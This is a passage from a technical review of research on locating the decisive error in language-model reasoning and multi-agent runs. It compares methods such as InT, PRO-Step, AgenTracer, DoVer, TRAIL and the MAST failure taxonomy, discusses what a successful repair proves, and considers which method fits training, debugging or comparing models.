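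*InT* follows the argument closely. A model with 4 billion parameters compares its failed solution with a reference solution, finds the first error that it never corrected, and writes one step to replace it. The researchers tried this on 334 hard mathematics problems that the model had failed 128 times each. They then gave it 32 attempts at each problem from several starting points:

| Starting point | Problems solved at least once | Successful attempts |
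|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 40 | 0.10% |
| The sound steps before the error | 31 | 0.07% |
| The sound steps and the original error | 29 | 0.07% |
| The sound steps and a replacement written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.17% |
| The sound steps and a replacement written with it | 80 | 1.56% |

Knowing where the error was did not help by itself. The model did no better when it restarted from the last sound step than when it started from the question alone, perhaps because it repeated the mistake or made a new one later. Supplying a replacement step did improve the results, but most of the improvement came from the reference solution. The researchers discarded replacements that revealed the final answer, but a replacement could still contain an idea that would have helped at other points in the solution.

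The researchers also compared replacement steps with hints taken from the first third of the reference solution. Of 176 problems, the model solved 11 with a hint and 18 with a replacement step. This suggests that a correction aimed at the error helps more than a general hint, but the comparison favoured the replacements because the researchers had chosen problems that the model failed even with hints.

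The replacements left 254 of the 334 problems unsolved. Some of these problems may have needed more than one correction. The same may be true of the runs that CausalFlow could not repair by changing a single step.

For training, the researchers collected 1,076 replacements that led to at least one correct answer. They trained the model on the sound steps and the replacement, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on 40 olympiad problems rose from 11.7% to 25.6%. Reinforcement learning alone raised it to 23.5%, so most of the improvement did not depend on naming a step. Across four tests, the average score was 34.9 with the replacements and 32.0 without them. The paper's own average shows a larger gap because it includes the training problems.

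### A repair that made the model worse

Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) tried a similar idea in *PRO-Step* and got a much worse result. Their 7-billion-parameter model answers questions by searching Wikipedia, and a grader judges each step. For 1,456 questions that the model had failed, they took its reasoning up to the last point where it was still sound, added the grader's criticism of what came next, and had the original, untrained version of the model continue from there. They added a repair to the training data if it led to a sufficiently better answer.

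The share of questions the model answered exactly right fell from 34.5% to 23.8%, and it did worse on all five test sets, although the training seemed to go better. The model learned to tell preferred steps from rejected ones 91% of the time, up from 81%.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to how the model wrote the repairs. Because it had just read a criticism, it discussed at length why the earlier step was wrong and chose the actions the criticism suggested. The model had therefore learned to respond to a criticism that it would not receive in normal use. The filter checked only the answers, so it could not detect the problem.

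*InT* reduced this risk by keeping the replacements short, typically under 200 tokens in a solution of about 7,000, and leaving everything after them out of the training data. Training on the rest of the repaired solution as well reduced the number of problems solved in one test from 202 to 111 out of 235. A repair that starts at the right step and fixes a run can therefore still be bad training material.

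### Keeping the steps before the error

The first wrong step can also separate the steps that training rewards from those it doesn't. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a process reward model only to find that step. A correct solution receives a reward of 1. In a wrong solution, the steps before the first error receive 0.5, and the error and everything after it receive 0. Ordinary training would penalise the steps before the error too. Among 3,000 wrong solutions, 88% contained at least one correct step before the first error, and on average these steps made up 34% of the solution.

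The method did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on all three models tested, by an average of 1.4 to 1.9 points across eight mathematics tests. Two other methods, which combine step judgements into one reward for the whole solution, mostly did worse than ordinary training. This is fairly good evidence that the position of the first error is useful in training, although the gains are small.

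Liu and colleagues also report that the model failed 8 of 30 competition questions on all 32 attempts but could solve each of them from at least one saved prefix. Extra attempts may explain this result, since 32 attempts from each prefix could add over a thousand per question. *InT* gave each starting point the same number of attempts and found no such benefit.

Rewarding every step before the error taught the model to split its reasoning into many short steps, so that more of the text came before the first step marked wrong. The researchers fixed this by not rewarding the last part of the text before the error, a stretch as long as the question. The method therefore needs only a rough idea of where the error is.

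This method also discourages every step from the first error onwards, whereas Cheng and colleagues' rule assigns no blame to steps after the worst one. In version A of the theatre sum, the method would discourage the slip and the missed check, but also the valid subtraction between them.

### Sending the verdict back to the agents

In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to identify the decisive error in runs by teams of agents. They made the training data, more than 2,000 labelled runs, in two ways. In failed runs, another model, given the right answer, corrected one step at a time, starting from the beginning, until a correction made the run succeed. In successful runs, they introduced an error into a randomly chosen step and kept the run if it then failed.

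When a planted error makes a previously successful run fail, the error is certain to be a cause of the failure. But there may be other causes too. If someone changes step 1 of a successful run of version A to 170 and the check then misses the error, the label will name only step 1, even though the check also contributed to the failure.

The researchers then gave the agents the tracer's reasoning before each new attempt, for three rounds. They report that existing systems improved by 4.8% to 14.2%, whereas one general self-criticism method using the larger GPT-4.1 made results worse.

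It is unclear how much of the gain came from naming a step. Without the right answer, the tracer found the labelled step in only 21% of the long Who&When logs and 37% of the short ones. The agents also received its whole explanation, which may have been useful even when the tracer named the wrong step. Giving agents the same explanation with a different step named would help separate the effect of the named step from that of the rest of the explanation, but the main results don't include this comparison.

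### Testing a suspected step

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats a named step as a hypothesis. It divides each failed run into trials, each made up of a plan and the steps that carry it out. For each trial, a language model names a suspect step and rewrites the plan or instruction at that point. The system then restores the run to that point and continues from there three times.

The hypothesis is validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. If fewer succeed but the agents carried out the change in at least two runs, the hypothesis is partially validated if those runs got clearly further than the original and refuted if they didn't. Any other result is inconclusive.

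In 234 trials on web research tasks, the researchers validated 49 hypotheses, partially validated 16 and refuted 46. The other 123 were inconclusive, and the inconclusive share ranged from 29% to 67% across three sets of tasks. The agents often did not carry out the new instruction, so its failure was weak evidence about the suspect step.

In one refuted case, the language model attributed the failure to the web agent not finding a file, but the agent had already opened it, and telling it to do so again changed nothing. In an inconclusive case, the new instruction was to go straight to the bottom of an article, but the web agent had no tool for that. The method solved three previously inconclusive cases after the researchers added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, which gave the system capabilities that rewriting a step could not supply.

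The test can also validate a harmless step, as CausalFlow's can. If someone merely rewords step 3 of version A, the check gets another chance to catch the slip, and at least two of the three runs succeed with probability

3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784.

A placebo like ReplayRCA's would guard against this.

Ma and colleagues found that several different changes could each repair the same failure, and they do not claim that a successful repair identifies the only cause. They judge their method by its repairs rather than by whether it matches a label. When they reviewed 29 of the Who&When failures, they considered the label uncertain in 14. In 9 of those, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each of which could contain its own decisive error.

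### What a successful repair proves

In version A, correcting either the slip or the check makes the run succeed, so a successful repair does not prove that the repaired step was the only cause. Changing a step that contains no mistake, such as step 2, can also work. The third premise is therefore true only if "justified" means that the change worked.

The result also depends on what replaces the step. Zhang defines a step's credit as the difference between the average outcome with that step and the average outcome with a replacement from a stated source, when both continue under the same conditions. If a correct check replaces the missed one in version A, the chance of success rises from 0 to 1. If the model simply tries the check again, it rises to 0.7. Both figures are correct because each measures the effect of a different replacement.

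A failed repair doesn't show that the step was correct either. In version B, correcting the slip leaves the answer wrong if the model misreads the price again. Under *DoVer*'s measure of progress, the slip could still count as partially validated, because the new run would have the right number of seats. A test based only on the answer would rule the slip out.

Despite these limits, intervening can reveal things that reading a log cannot. Zhang describes two imaginary worlds with identical logs, in which an agent's action depends on something the logs leave out. The action raises the average reward by a half in one world and lowers it by a half in the other, but no one could tell which world they were in by reading the log.

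Correcting a step can also rescue one run without preventing the next failure. After someone writes 180 in step 1 of a failed run, the model still has a 0.3 chance of making the same slip next time.

### Marking every error

One alternative is to record all the errors in a run. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four annotators did this for 148 runs of agents that searched for information or fixed software. They found 841 errors, an average of 5.7 per run, and recorded the type, location, evidence and likely impact of each. About 42% were formatting errors or failures to follow instructions, and many of these had little impact. Failures of outside services were rare but could be catastrophic.

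Each run took 30 to 40 minutes to annotate, not much longer than the roughly 30 minutes the Who&When experts needed to name one step per run, though the logs were different. In 2025, the best model got both the type and the location right for only 11% of the errors. Models have since improved greatly, so that score is mainly of historical interest.

For versions A and B of the theatre sum, such a list would include both the slip in step 1 and the second error, so a developer would be less likely to overlook the check or the misread price.

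But the list doesn't show how the errors combine. It would contain two errors for each version, although correcting one is enough only in version A. The impact ratings are also judgements, not experimental results. A developer could use the list to choose candidates, then test the effect of correcting them separately and together.

### Counting kinds of failure

Another alternative is to look for patterns across many runs. The best-known scheme is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts failures in 1,642 runs from seven agent frameworks into 14 kinds, in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor verification of the results. One run can contain several kinds of failure.

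An early version of the study used expert annotators on 150 tasks. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the researchers also tried clearer roles for the agents and better coordination, but these alone were not enough. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their prediction that improved base models "will be insufficient to address the full taxonomy". Repeating the counts with newer models is a good way to test that prediction.

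*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used MAST to compare agents built on three models. Gemini-3-Flash had fewer of the failures MAST lists and diagnosed problems more accurately. Incorrect verification occurred in 9.1% of runs, and verification failures strongly predicted task failure. The verification failures may not have caused all of the task failures, since a hard task can lead to both a poor check and a wrong answer.

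Such counts are most useful when they include successful runs. In a thousand runs of version A, the model makes about 300 slips, and the check misses 90 of them. The worse check from earlier would miss 240. Whichever check the model uses, every failed run contains a slip that the check missed. Counting the successful runs as well shows that one check catches 70% of slips and the other only 20%.

A fixed list of failure types misses some failures. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and keep some information private. Some of their failures fit no MAST category, and some MAST categories, such as losing the conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. Investigators need to keep reading individual runs to find failures that the list doesn't cover.

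A single hospital incident is likewise a poor guide to which problems will recur, which is a reason to analyse incidents in groups, as Peerally and colleagues recommend. But hospitals may wait years for enough similar cases, and those cases will differ in many ways. A developer can often run the same agent thousands of times on the same tasks, then change one part and count the failures again.

### Choosing a method for the purpose

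One named step is often enough to resume a failed run. The first wrong step is a natural choice because everything before it is sound, although the *InT* results suggest the model may also need help with what to write next.

Training can use the same boundary well, but labels on later steps may help when a model often recovers from its mistakes. For this reason, Kim and colleagues kept judging steps after an error in their main method. They used these judgements to choose training examples, without needing to decide which flawed step mattered most. After this training, 26.8% of the model's correct answers followed at least one flawed step, compared with 40.3% when they chose examples using only the final answers. The number of correct answers also rose, from 447 to 474 out of 1,500.

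For investigating one serious failure, a full list of errors, with a test of each important one, is usually more useful than error counts. Counts could hide a rare error that deleted a customer's data among hundreds of formatting mistakes. They are better for comparing models or deciding what to improve first. *TraceSIR* (2026) combines the two approaches by diagnosing individual runs and then summarising the patterns across them, though its reports are designed for a moderate number of runs.

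The best way to test a repair is with a fresh set of runs, however the developer chose it. If a better check reduces the proportion of wrong answers from 24% to 9%, it was worth making, even if the multiplication had been labelled as the faulty step every time.
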